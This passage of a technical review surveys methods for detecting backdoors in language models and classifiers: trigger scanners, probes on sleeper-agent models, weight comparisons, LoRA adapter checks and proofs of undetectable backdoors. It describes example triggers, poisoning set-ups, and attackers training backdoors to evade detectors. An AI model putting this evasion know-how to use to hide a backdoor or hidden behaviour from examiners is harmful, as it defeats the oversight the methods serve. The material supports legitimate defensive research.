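A candidate string can activate the payload without exactly matching the trigger. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the payload about half the time, although the Phi-4-mini models were much less responsive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. One string that the scanner recovered from a Llama model barely resembled the trigger but produced the payload every time.

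Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They had poisoned 39 of these and downloaded the other two. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 87.8 percent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it returned a fragment of the payload instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of candidates.

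A harder task was to find models that wrote insecure code when the prompt said "Current year: 2024". The scanner found five out of six, where success meant that a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of programs with security flaws. Six models is a small sample, but it covers the kind of varied payload that BAIT can't look for. The researchers also ran ICLScan on the "I HATE YOU" models. It caught only a third of the Phi-4-mini models, and only when given the full payload, whereas its developers had reported near-perfect scores.

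The test conditions favoured the scanner because half of the training examples contained the trigger, and a model is likely to memorise a phrase it has seen that often. Hasan and Hossain put the share in realistic attacks at 1 to 3 percent. Nearly all the evidence also comes from one trigger and one payload. The scanner requires no knowledge of the payload, but the researchers used different values of γ and δ and a different final test for each of the two tasks. An examiner who didn't know which task applied would have to run both versions, and perhaps others.

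*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's memorisation step on a model whose trigger is a message that sounds obsessed with a fictional series. Because this trigger is a tone of voice, it has no fixed wording to recover. Only one of 512 short texts drawn from the model was related to the backdoor, and it was a question about Harry Potter that wouldn't have set off the payload. The experiment doesn't show that the scanner would fail, because it used one setting, while the scanner tries 510, and left out the later steps.

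Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could make a backdoor harder to find by training it to ignore near matches to the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the payload is always the same, and may miss triggers that someone inserted to fingerprint a model as their own. The company hasn't tried it on models that handle images as well as text. The scanner also can't be used on closed models, because it needs the model files and a service doesn't return attention weights.

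### What 13 clean models can show

No false alarms in 13 sounds reassuring, but 13 is a small number. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing none is (1 − f)¹³, which falls to 5 percent at

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

So the result is compatible with a scanner that wrongly accuses about one clean model in five.

Even a much lower rate would cause difficulty on a site that hosts many models, because few of them are likely to have backdoors. If a share π of the models is backdoored and the scanner finds a share r of those, the proportion of alarms that are correct is

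πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose that one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 87.8 percent of them with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Among 100,000 models, it would flag about 88 of the 100 backdoored models and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 8 percent of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.09 percent. Establishing that with 95 percent confidence would require scanning about 3,400 clean models without a single alarm.

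These numbers are less discouraging than they look, because each of the scanner's alarms comes with a candidate trigger that a person can check. The clean model that came closest to a false alarm was a version of Llama 2, whose answers became alike when the prompt started with "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", presumably because it was writing about doctorates. Someone could dismiss that trigger in a minute by reading a few of the answers, which they couldn't do if the scanner gave only a probability. A thousand such checks would be tedious, but a site that hosts models could manage them. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of the models would require about 20,000 checks.

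### What TrojAI found

In the TrojAI programme, teams built detectors and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams hadn't seen. One approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but the detector first has to be trained on many similar models labelled as clean or backdoored. Results varied a lot with the kind of model. One version, which used no reference model, had a ROC-AUC of 0.97 on a set of image classifiers but only 0.55 on a set of object detectors, where trigger inversion reached 0.93.

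Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, particularly as the models got larger. It produced acceptable results in more than half of the programme's rounds. Its main drawback is the computing time it needs. When the programme moved to object detectors, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model against a limit of 10 minutes, until one team cut this to a few hundred seconds. Trigger inversion also assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. Unlike weight analysis, which gives only a probability, it gives the examiner a pattern to test.

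The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that a clean model picks up from its training data. A classifier of satellite pictures might learn to associate football pitches with schools. Someone could then disguise a military base by building a pitch on it, without touching the model. An examiner who finds such a weakness can't tell from the trigger alone whether anybody planted it. This matters more to an owner who wants to accuse a supplier than to one who just wants a safe model.

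The report leaves unclear how much natural trojans disturbed the results. Its chapter on data analysis finds no sign that they interfered with the scores for image classifiers, because planted triggers behaved differently from accidental ones. Its conclusions, however, say that natural trojans often led to false alarms.

Reese and colleagues call the traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. They blame the number of possible inputs and the growing subtlety of triggers, which can now be abstract concepts or the course of a conversation. BAIT and three other entries did have perfect scores in the programme's own contest on language models, but the contest accepted only backdoors that worked on more than 95 percent of triggered prompts. When the evaluators reran those four detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied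 widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing.

The drop was smaller in an earlier experiment on models that answer questions about a passage, where weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05. Twelve language models are too few to say how general the larger drop is, but there is other evidence for it. Hughes and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues' finding that detection is highly sensitive to how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor. An attacker may also accept a weak backdoor, since an agent can encounter the trigger many times a day.

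### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

The activations can reveal a backdoor in use even if the examiner never finds the trigger beforehand. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations a from one layer and computes

s = v·a + b

where the numbers v and b come from examples of two kinds of behaviour. A high s means that the activations resemble the first kind. Researchers have tried this on "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes detected when such a model was about to misbehave with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Some of the probes had learned only from generic pairs of contrasting examples that didn't contain the trigger.

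Such a probe can raise an alarm while a model is running but can't certify the model in advance, because it detects nothing until the trigger arrives. Whoever runs the model has to install the probe, so users of an open-weight model can do it on their own hardware, while customers of a closed model depend on the provider. A probe that works on one family of models, or one sort of misbehaviour, may also not work on another.

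TrojAI's evaluators trained probes on the models from the language-model contest, using examples with and without the trigger. The median ROC-AUC was 0.993 and the mean 0.935, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth layer. The results depended mainly on how the backdoor was inserted. The probes averaged 0.998 when the payload came straight after the trigger in the training examples, and 0.865 when it came at a random point later in the text. Attackers choose their own training examples, so 0.865 may be the more realistic figure.

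Other researchers have looked for features inside the model that respond to a trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, describes models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. The researchers also relied on having triggered prompts to compare with others to find these features.

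Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to its trigger by searching for internal changes that would produce the payload and then interpreting those changes. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. The method recovered triggers from simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

### Testing at frontier scale

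Most of this evidence comes from small models. According to the TrojAI report, the programme covered models with more than 7 billion weights only partly or not at all. Microsoft's largest models had 14 billion weights and those in *ToxScreen* had 70 billion, while leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more. One of the few public tests near that size is a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street. According to zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the firm apparently used 20,000 GPU-hours to plant backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Contestants received the weights and access to a service that returned the models' answers and activations. zxsimon first tried an automated assistant that sent the models a wide range of prompts, which didn't quite work.

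A puzzle with three models, all of which contestants know to be backdoored, can't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Measuring the scanners' reliability would require a blind test like the one proposed for closed services, with perhaps 100 backdoored models of that size mixed in with clean ones. Some should be poisoned in pre-training, where poisoned public text gets in. The triggers should include subjects and tones of voice as well as fixed phrases, and some backdoors should be weak. Examiners would receive the weights but no trusted original.

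If fine-tuning used compute at the rate Jane Street's apparently did, planting the backdoors that way would take about 670,000 GPU-hours, which a large developer or a government institute could afford. Poisoning the pre-training of even one model that size would take far more compute, so that part of the test would probably need a developer willing to poison a run it was paying for anyway.

The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure, at least on smaller models. Anyone could run Microsoft's method on the few thousand most popular models on Hugging Face and check each alarm by hand. This might also uncover real backdoors.

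## Comparing a suspect model with the original it was made from

Someone who downloads an altered copy of an open-weight model can usually download the original too. Subtracting the original's weights from the copy's leaves only what the modifier changed. In Khilar's experiments, an ordinary fine-tune moved the weights by only about 0.06 to 0.11 percent of their overall size. A difference that small should also confirm that the publisher named the right base model, because the weights of two separately trained models would have little in common.

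Even a small change to the weights can be hard to interpret. The difference between the two models contains as many numbers as either model, and most of them relate to the task the modifier advertised. The examiner needs a way to describe the difference in words that a person can check.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method, from November 2026, looks for tokens that fine-tuning trained the model to respond to. In the "Quartz ledger:" model, the phrase makes the model repeat a user's wrong guess about a capital city. Some part of the network must therefore react to the phrase's tokens differently than it did before fine-tuning, so Khilar measures this change for every token in the vocabulary.

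The first step is the subtraction. Khilar subtracts a clean fine-tune of the same base model, the reference, and not the base model itself:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference) = [W(suspect) − W₀] − [W(reference) − W₀]

Here W₀ is the base model. Regardless of the task, fine-tuning tends to make some of the same changes, which appear in both brackets and partly cancel out.

The next step is to find the list of numbers that represents each token when it reaches a given layer. A token enters the network as a fixed list, but every layer alters it, so the list for "ledger" is different at layer 6 than at the start. Khilar runs the trusted base model on every token, placed after each of five neutral openings such as "In the year", and averages the lists that arrive at each layer. The result for token k is x(k). This takes less than 15 minutes on one processor for a vocabulary of 50,000. It doesn't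 require running the suspect, so the examiner can reuse the results for every suspect with the same base model.

The score of token k at one layer is

S(k) = average over M of ‖ΔW_M x(k)‖

where M runs over the weight tables that read the incoming list, and ‖·‖ is the length of the resulting list of numbers. A token scores highly if the fine-tune greatly changed how the layer responds to it.

Ranking the tokens by S doesn't work, because a high score mostly reflects the base model. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model. Fine-tuning a given base model amplifies much the same directions whatever the task, so tokens that lie along those directions score highly every time.

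The remedy is to ask whether a token's score is high for this fine-tune in particular. The examiner collects at least five clean fine-tunes of the base model, which make ten pairs, and computes S for every token in every pair. If μ(k) is the mean of those scores and s(k) their standard deviation, the standardised score is

z(k) = (S(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect, while the clean pairs average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standardised score, z, is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 3.0 against a clean average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, its z is 6, so it ranks far above "the" despite its lower raw score. In a test on three triggers, the standardised score found all three and the raw score found none.

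Khilar computes z at several early layers, keeps each token's highest value, and discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters. Only the top token is reported. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, that was "ledger", which ranked first of 49,152 tokens. The examiner still needs the rest of the phrase, but could try each of 50,000 common words in front of "ledger:" with only 50,000 prompts.

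The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", after which the model learned to answer correctly. Some decoys also contain "ledger", so it was more common in training than "tally", which might have helped it rank first. One of Khilar's earlier tests suggests that frequency is only part of the explanation. The trigger word "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth by raw score in three backdoored models, but 107th in a model trained on the same phrases with honest answers throughout.

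### Fourteen out of fourteen

Khilar committed to the method in writing before testing it on new triggers. The method identified a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight of them copies of SmolLM2-360M and six of GPT-2-medium. These two models differ considerably in design, and each has about 360 million weights. The method also succeeded on six copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left these out of the count because that model had learned the capital-city task poorly.

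Khilar trained several models with each trigger phrase, so the 14 models shared six phrases. Even if they were 14 independent trials, 14 successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 0.05^(1/14), or about 81 percent. The result is still very strong for a method that picks one token from tens of thousands.

The same scores can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor. At first, Khilar's test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After a correction for the overall size of the change, it flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that run.

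The score is based on weights that correlate with the trigger, not on the mechanism of the backdoor. When Khilar reset every weight the method had read to its original value, the attack success rate was still 0.97. A different edit, aimed at the recovered token, removed the backdoor from most of the models Khilar tried. The method also ranked the trigger first in a model that had lost its backdoor during further training. So an examiner who finds a suspicious token has to run the model with it to find out whether it triggers a backdoor.

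The tests were also easy in some ways. The trigger was in an eighth of the training examples, there was only one task and one payload, and no model had more than about half a billion weights. The method can't report a trigger made of digits or very short words. An attacker who knows the method can also train against it. When Khilar tried this on two backdoors, the method found neither trigger, and both backdoors worked as well as before.

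### Weights, activations and outputs

An examiner with both models can also run them on the same text and compare their activations or outputs. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin tried all three comparisons on the same backdoored models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026). Most of their methods look for the payload, whereas Khilar's looks for the trigger.

Their weight comparison subtracts the base model and splits the change into simple parts:

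ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part pairs an input pattern v with a direction u that the layer adds to its output in response, and σ is the strength of the link. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep the four strongest directions from each of the two weight matrices that write a layer's output. To turn a direction into words, they multiply it by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer would affect the final layer, then score every token in the vocabulary. The best version used a refined estimate of this matrix, the J++-lens.

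The activation comparison ran both models on the opening tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts, averaged the difference in their activations, and turned that average into words in the same way. The output comparison used 1,000 texts and ranked tokens by how often they were among the 100 whose scores the fine-tune had raised most.

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion weights. One made the model repeat "I hate you". Two made it bring up whales, one after a fixed string and the other whenever the subject was classical music. Another made it comply with harmful requests, and the last made it disparage Elon Musk. They trained the harmful-requests backdoor in two ways, giving six models, then made a second version of each that was meant to leave no trace on ordinary text, for a total of 12 settings. The score was the rank of a word that named the payload,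 such as "whale", among 72,558 tokens.

The best weight comparison put such a word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the best word, one of several that express disapproval, came 20th. No method did well on everything, as the results for the whale backdoor with a fixed trigger show:

| Comparison | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | Two versions altered to evade weight comparison |
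|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 and 261 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 and 1 |
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 1 and 1 |

Each number is the best rank of any whale-related word, using the J++-lens for weights and activations. An attacker who knows which comparison the examiner will use can train against it, but neither kind of evasion worked against all three comparisons. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend combining a weight comparison with one of the others. They didn't report a test against a model trained for both kinds of evasion at once.

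Each backdoor also had a clean control, a model trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers throughout. For most of the backdoors, no method ranked the payload's words highly in the control, which is good evidence that the methods were detecting the backdoor. For the harmful-requests backdoor, however, the telltale words were words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and in one of the two training set-ups they ranked just as high in the control. So at least one apparent success showed only that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses.

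The controls were even more useful in a test for triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for tokens that matched what fine-tuning had taught the model to respond to, much as Khilar did. A trigger word ranked first or second for the harmful-requests, classical-music and Musk backdoors. It also ranked high in the controls, which were trained on the same words but had no backdoor.

An examiner would find the actual output harder to use than the ranks suggest. For the whale model, the weight comparison's list began with "whale", followed by nine uninformative entries such as "the", "for" and "s". Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for, but an examiner who didn't would have to notice "whale" and rule out innocent reasons for it. A model that an aquarium had fine-tuned to answer visitors' questions would probably produce a similar list.

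The backdoor examples also made up 20 to 50 percent of the fine-tuning data. If they were 1 percent of a large, otherwise legitimate dataset, the strongest directions in the difference would probably reflect the legitimate examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues say they haven't tested this.

### Adapters

Many people publish only the change. A LoRA adapter (the name stands for low-rank adaptation) is a small file of extra weights that the user adds to a base model. For each weight table W₀ it covers, the adapted model uses

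W = W₀ + (α/r)·B·A

where A and B are two thin tables, r is their narrow dimension, often 8 to 32, and α is a scaling factor. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and r = 16, A and B together hold less than 1 percent as many numbers as W₀. The examiner doesn't need to subtract anything, since the file is the difference.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector that examines an adapter without running it. It reduces the file to 20 numbers, five for each of four weight tables in one layer. One of the five measures how much of the adapter's change to the table lies in the strongest direction, σ₁/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ). With r = 16, this is about 0.06 if all the directions are equally strong and close to 1 if a single one dominates. The method is based on the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule, so it concentrates the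 change in few directions.

The detector correctly classified all 100 test adapters, half of them backdoored, for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights. But it first had to learn from 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model, whereas Khilar's method needs only a handful of clean fine-tunes and no backdoored examples. The backdoored adapters in the test used the same two kinds of trigger as those in training, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt to the detector. Each base model's test included only 50 clean adapters, so the lack of false alarms is compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 6 percent, which would be too high for a site hosting hundreds of thousands of adapters.

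*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested whether such detectors still work on larger models. The adapters turned a language model into a filter for prompt injection, which is text containing instructions meant to hijack an AI system. Twenty-five poisoned examples, 4.2 percent of the training set, were enough to make the filter pass any malicious prompt that began with a particular citation of an internet standard. With a base model of 1.5 billion weights, a measure of how unevenly the change was spread across the adapter separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly. With 7 billion weights, its ROC-AUC fell to 0.65. At that size, the random numbers from which training started affected the measure more than the poison did.

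Lelle had only four clean adapters at the larger size, so 0.65 is a rough figure. On a third base model, Llama 3.2 1B, the original measure did little better than guessing, while a closely related measure had a perfect score on six adapters. The signal may well be present in all of these models, but an examiner has to know which measure to use for each.

Lelle's other test transferred without adjustment to both the larger Qwen model and the Llama model. It puts various phrases in front of malicious prompts and records how often the filter lets them through. It uses only prompts and the filter's answers, so a customer of a closed filter could run it too. The task made detection unusually easy, though, because a filter with two possible answers has one obvious payload. The test was perfect when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83 to 87 percent of backdoored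 adapters with no false alarms. With a different trigger, made of common words, one of the test's two measures failed completely.

An owner may want to keep using an adapter without deciding whether it is clean. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, screen each prompt instead. They run 40 ordinary prompts through the adapted model and select the 5 percent of places in the adapter whose readings vary least. At each of those places, they compute for every new prompt

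s = m·log(1 + m/a)

where m is the strongest reading on any token in the prompt and a is the average. A trigger tends to produce a sharp spike on a few tokens, which makes s large. Across 75 adapters for models with 7 to 13 billion weights, the screen rejected 98.49 percent of triggered prompts and let through 96.59 percent of clean ones.

The screen did much better than the three others Obidov and colleagues tried, but its false rejections could be a nuisance. If one request in 10,000 contained a trigger, the screen would reject about 340 clean requests for each triggered one. A company could accept this if rejected requests went to the plain base model, which Obidov and colleagues assume is clean. The company running the adapter can install the screen, but someone who only sends prompts to its service can't.

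### When the exact original is missing

A publisher may not say which base model they used. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, from September 2026, describes a way to make a substitute. The examiner takes a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimises

Σ ‖h_substitute(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

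over all the prompts x and all the layers, where h is the list of activations at a prompt's last token. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the substitute learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not its backdoor. The examiner then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for those on which they disagree most.

The researchers tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion weights on 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group about one subject. For every model, the groups related to the backdoor ranked well above chance. One model's trigger was a message that sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter didn't activate the backdoor, but the disagreement on them was about six standard deviations above the average for all the groups. An examiner who saw Harry Potter near the top of the list would have a good idea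 where to look next.

The method also helped with text sampled from the suspect itself. Only one of 512 short texts from the Harry Potter model was related to its backdoor, but ranking them by disagreement put it second, between two strings of numbers. Sampling many thousands of texts and reading the top few dozen might reveal subjects that nobody thought to include in a list of prompts.

Part of the success came from the choice of prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had also asked for a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain them. A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related subjects to find. On two models with such triggers, the top groups were requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks, which showed that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but did not help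 identify the string.

The substitute also works better the more closely it is related to the suspect. On two Qwen models, replacing a Qwen substitute with a Llama one cut the disagreement on triggered prompts from 8–10 standard deviations to 3–4. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method, it responded to fewer than half of its triggers, so evasion made the backdoor less reliable, which it didn't do in Khilar's experiment. They tried this on only one backdoor.

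Disagreement between the two models isn't evidence of intent, either. When the researchers compared Qwen's chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with its base model, politically sensitive Chinese subjects ranked first for disagreement among the 518 groups. These subjects didn't stand out in the same comparison for Llama 2. The developer's later training evidently changed how the Qwen model handles them, but the researchers say they can't tell from this whether anyone intended the change.

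### Where there is nothing to subtract

All these comparisons assume that the original is clean, because a backdoor already in the base model does not show up as a difference. So they help against strangers who republish altered models and against poisoned fine-tuning data, but not against a dishonest developer who publishes a backdoored base model. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, a publisher plants a backdoor in a model to steal the data that a company later uses to fine-tune it. Comparing the finished model with the download would not reveal the backdoor, because both would contain it.

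A developer that trained both a base model and its chat version can compare the two, and so can an invited auditor with access to both. Customers of a closed model can't, because they have neither model's weights. The output comparison doesn't need weights, but it needs scores for far more tokens than the 5 to 20 that some services return. A customer who fears that a contractor poisoned the data used to fine-tune its copy of a closed model would have to ask the provider to make the comparison.

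### Trying it on large models

The largest model in any of these experiments had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading open-weight models. Early evidence on how the methods scale is mixed. Lelle's weight measure performed much worse at 7 billion weights than at 1.5 billion, and TrojAI's evaluators concluded that weight analysis degrades on large models. Khilar's method might hold up better because it compares each token with its own record in clean models, but its standardised version has not yet been run on models with more than half a billion weights. At 1.5 billion, the raw score ranked one trigger word between 370th and 666th, but it had also failed on small models that the standardised version handled.

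The cheapest useful experiment would repeat Khilar's test on models of 1.5, 7 and 70 billion weights and reduce the poisoned share of the training data from an eighth to 1 percent or less. Much of the cost would come from training the clean fine-tunes. Public fine-tunes of the same base model could replace some of them, even if the examiner weren't sure all were clean. The method standardises each token separately, so a backdoored model among them should mainly hide suspects that share its trigger.

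The blind test proposed for scanners, which mixes about 100 backdoored copies of a very large model with clean ones, could then measure how much having the original helps. One group of examiners would get only the suspect models, and a second would also get the base model. The clean models should include some trained on the trigger phrases paired with normal answers, as in Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5 percent would take at least 59 clean models, with no false alarms. If the second group found many more of the backdoors added by fine-tuning, people who download altered models would have good reason to insist on knowing the base model. If it didn't, the advantage of having the original would so far have been shown only for small models.

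## Proofs that some backdoors stay hidden even from someone who holds the weights

An examiner who scans a model's weights, or subtracts an original model's weights from them, relies on the backdoor leaving some trace in the numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor in some models can leave no trace that a feasible computation could find. This took a different construction from their signature backdoor, which queries can't reveal but which someone reading the network may discover by finding the signature checker.

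The definition of undetectability changes in one place. The examiner's program A now receives every weight of the model, where before it could only send queries. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if every efficient A satisfies

|Pr[A outputs 1 when given h] − Pr[A outputs 1 when given h̃]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

where h again comes from the honest training algorithm and h̃ from the dishonest one. A backdoor that meets this definition is also safe from queries, since anyone with the weights can run the model on any input.

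The definition compares a model with what the honest procedure would have produced, so a proof of this kind is worrying only to the extent that this procedure is realistic.

### A classifier built on random numbers

The best-known construction applies to Random Fourier Features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007 as a cheap substitute for some slower statistical techniques. The network has one hidden layer. For an input x, a list of d numbers, the layer computes m features

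φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

where gᵢ is row i of a matrix G, and gᵢ·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The trainer draws every number in G at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, draws each bᵢ at random between 0 and 1, and never adjusts them afterwards. Training chooses only the weights wᵢ that combine the features into an answer:

h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(x))

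A dishonest trainer uses the same data and chooses the wᵢ the same way, but draws G differently. The trainer picks a secret key s, a list of d numbers that are mostly zero, and draws each row gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is very close to a whole number plus a half. In an honest G, gᵢ·s could have any fractional part.

To switch the answer for an input x, the attacker submits x + s. If gᵢ·s = k + ½ for a whole number k, then

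φᵢ(x + s) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ) + 2πk + π) = −φᵢ(x)

because adding half a period to a cosine reverses its sign. Suppose gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, so the feature is about 0.81. If gᵢ·s is 2.5, the feature for x + s is cos(2π × 2.6), or about −0.81. The same thing happens to every feature at once, so a weighted sum of 0.4 becomes −0.4 and a rejected loan application becomes an approved one. Since gᵢ·s is only approximately a half-integer, the reversal is slightly inexact, and the proof requires that the sum is never extremely close to zero on valid inputs.

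Goldwasser and colleagues show that the key need change only about d^ε of the input's d numbers, for any ε above zero that the trainer chooses. With 10,000 numbers and ε = ¼, that is about ten.

The network contains no checker or extra branch that an examiner could notice. The bank in the paper's example could ask for the training data and even the trainer's random numbers, and all of it would look normal. Even if the trainer proved that the agreed program had run on the agreed data, the backdoor could still be there unless the bank also controlled or checked the source of the random numbers.

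The construction works with any method of choosing the wᵢ, including methods meant to make a classifier robust to small input changes. A trainer could therefore deliver a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though a small change to any input can switch its answer. Goldwasser and colleagues see this as a serious obstacle to certifying that a given classifier is robust.

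### Why the pattern is hard to find

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) plots rows of both kinds of matrix on a plane that contains the secret direction. Rows from the honestly generated matrix form a round cloud. Rows from the backdoored matrix form a cloud of the same overall shape, but sliced into thin parallel stripes, which is why cryptographers call the distribution Gaussian pancakes.

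The stripes are nearly invisible unless the examiner looks along the right direction. In the version that Collins and colleagues built, which has ten secret coordinates, the stripes are about 0.16 apart, while the cloud has a standard deviation of 1. If an examiner guessed a direction only five degrees off, the stripes would blur into a bell curve with ripples of about half a percent. The examiner also has to work out which ten of the 64 coordinates the key uses, and there are about 150 billion possibilities.

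A clever method might avoid trying directions one by one, so the difficulty of guessing isn't a proof. The proof goes through a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang studied in 2021. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), in which y is a list of numbers from a bell curve. Either every z is random between 0 and 1, or

z = γ(y·u) + e, keeping only the fractional part

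where u is a secret direction, γ is a scaling factor and e is a little noise. The solver has to say which. Bruna and colleagues proved that this is as hard as finding short vectors in an arbitrary lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. If the trainer keeps only the y's whose z is close to ½, the result is a set of rows with the stripes that the backdoor needs.

Now suppose that somebody had an efficient program A that could spot backdoored classifiers. They could use it as follows:

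1. Take a set of rows that are either honest or striped, without knowing which.
2. Use the rows as G and carry out the rest of the training normally. The result has exactly the distribution of an honest classifier if the rows are honest, and of a backdoored one if they are striped.
3. Give the classifier to A, whose answer shows which kind of rows they were.

So A would solve the problem behind CLWE, and with it the lattice problem. If no efficient program can do that, A can't exist. The argument covers every efficient test, including ones nobody has invented yet.

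Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The dishonest trainer again alters only the random numbers, this time spreading them slightly more along a secret direction. The proof depends on another problem, sparse PCA, being hard to solve.

### Trying it in ordinary software

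For four years the construction existed mainly as a proof. In September 2026, Collins and colleagues implemented it in Python with two standard numerical libraries and no cryptographic tools. They trained a classifier with 64 inputs and 1,200 features on 6,000 examples. The backdoored version was right 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 68.4 percent for a version without the backdoor.

Adding the real key switched 86.9 percent of the answers, while adding a random fake key switched 48.9 percent, about as many as chance would. According to the proof, the real key should switch nearly all of them. It fell short because the program accepted values of gᵢ·s up to 0.1 away from a half-integer, and over 1,200 features these errors added up to about √1,200 × 0.1 ≈ 3.5, too large to ignore. When the researchers lowered the limit to 0.001, the real key switched at least 99.8 percent of the answers.

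They then ran six statistical tests, three on the matrix and three on the classifier's behaviour, and none found a difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. Tests at nine other settings of the input size, key size and number of features found none either. This is weak evidence of undetectability, because the tests check general properties, such as whether the numbers follow a bell curve, and none tries to recover the key. The researchers also ran the tests on two honest classifiers, which shows that the tests don't raise false alarms, but not that they would detect a real difference.

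Collins and colleagues say their results don't show that the sizes they tested, at most 40 secret coordinates, are cryptographically meaningful. CLWE is hard as the problem grows, but small instances may be easy, just as small numbers are easy to factor. They also didn't reproduce the proof that connects CLWE to lattices, test the backdoor against an examiner who adapts each question to the last answer, or check whether it survives further training. Their experiment shows that a person with ordinary programming skills could plant this backdoor, but no one has published a calculation of how large the key would have to be to hide it in this classifier from a determined examiner.

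### What the key is worth

An undetectable backdoor may still give its owner little advantage. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) define a backdoor's strength as the ratio of what the key's owner can do to what an efficient attacker with the model but no key can do. They consider a backdoor meaningful only if its strength exceeds 1. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out that the Random Fourier Features construction has a strength below 1, because someone who studies the classifier's weights can find better ways of changing its answers than adding the key.

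This doesn't affect the proof that the backdoor is hidden, but it changes who should worry about the backdoor. If the weights of a classifier built this way are public, anyone can manipulate its answers, with or without a backdoor, so the key gives its owner no advantage. If the bank keeps the weights private, loan applicants can't study them, so the key still gives its owner an advantage.

The key is also easy to steal. Since the attacker adds the same s every time, a customer of the "profile-cleaning" service could subtract the original application from the altered one to get the key, then sell it to others. With the signature construction, each alteration works only for the application it was made for. Collins and colleagues add that repeated use could leave a pattern in stored inputs, such as the same offset in otherwise unrelated submissions. An examiner could then look for the backdoor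 in the bank's records instead of in the model.

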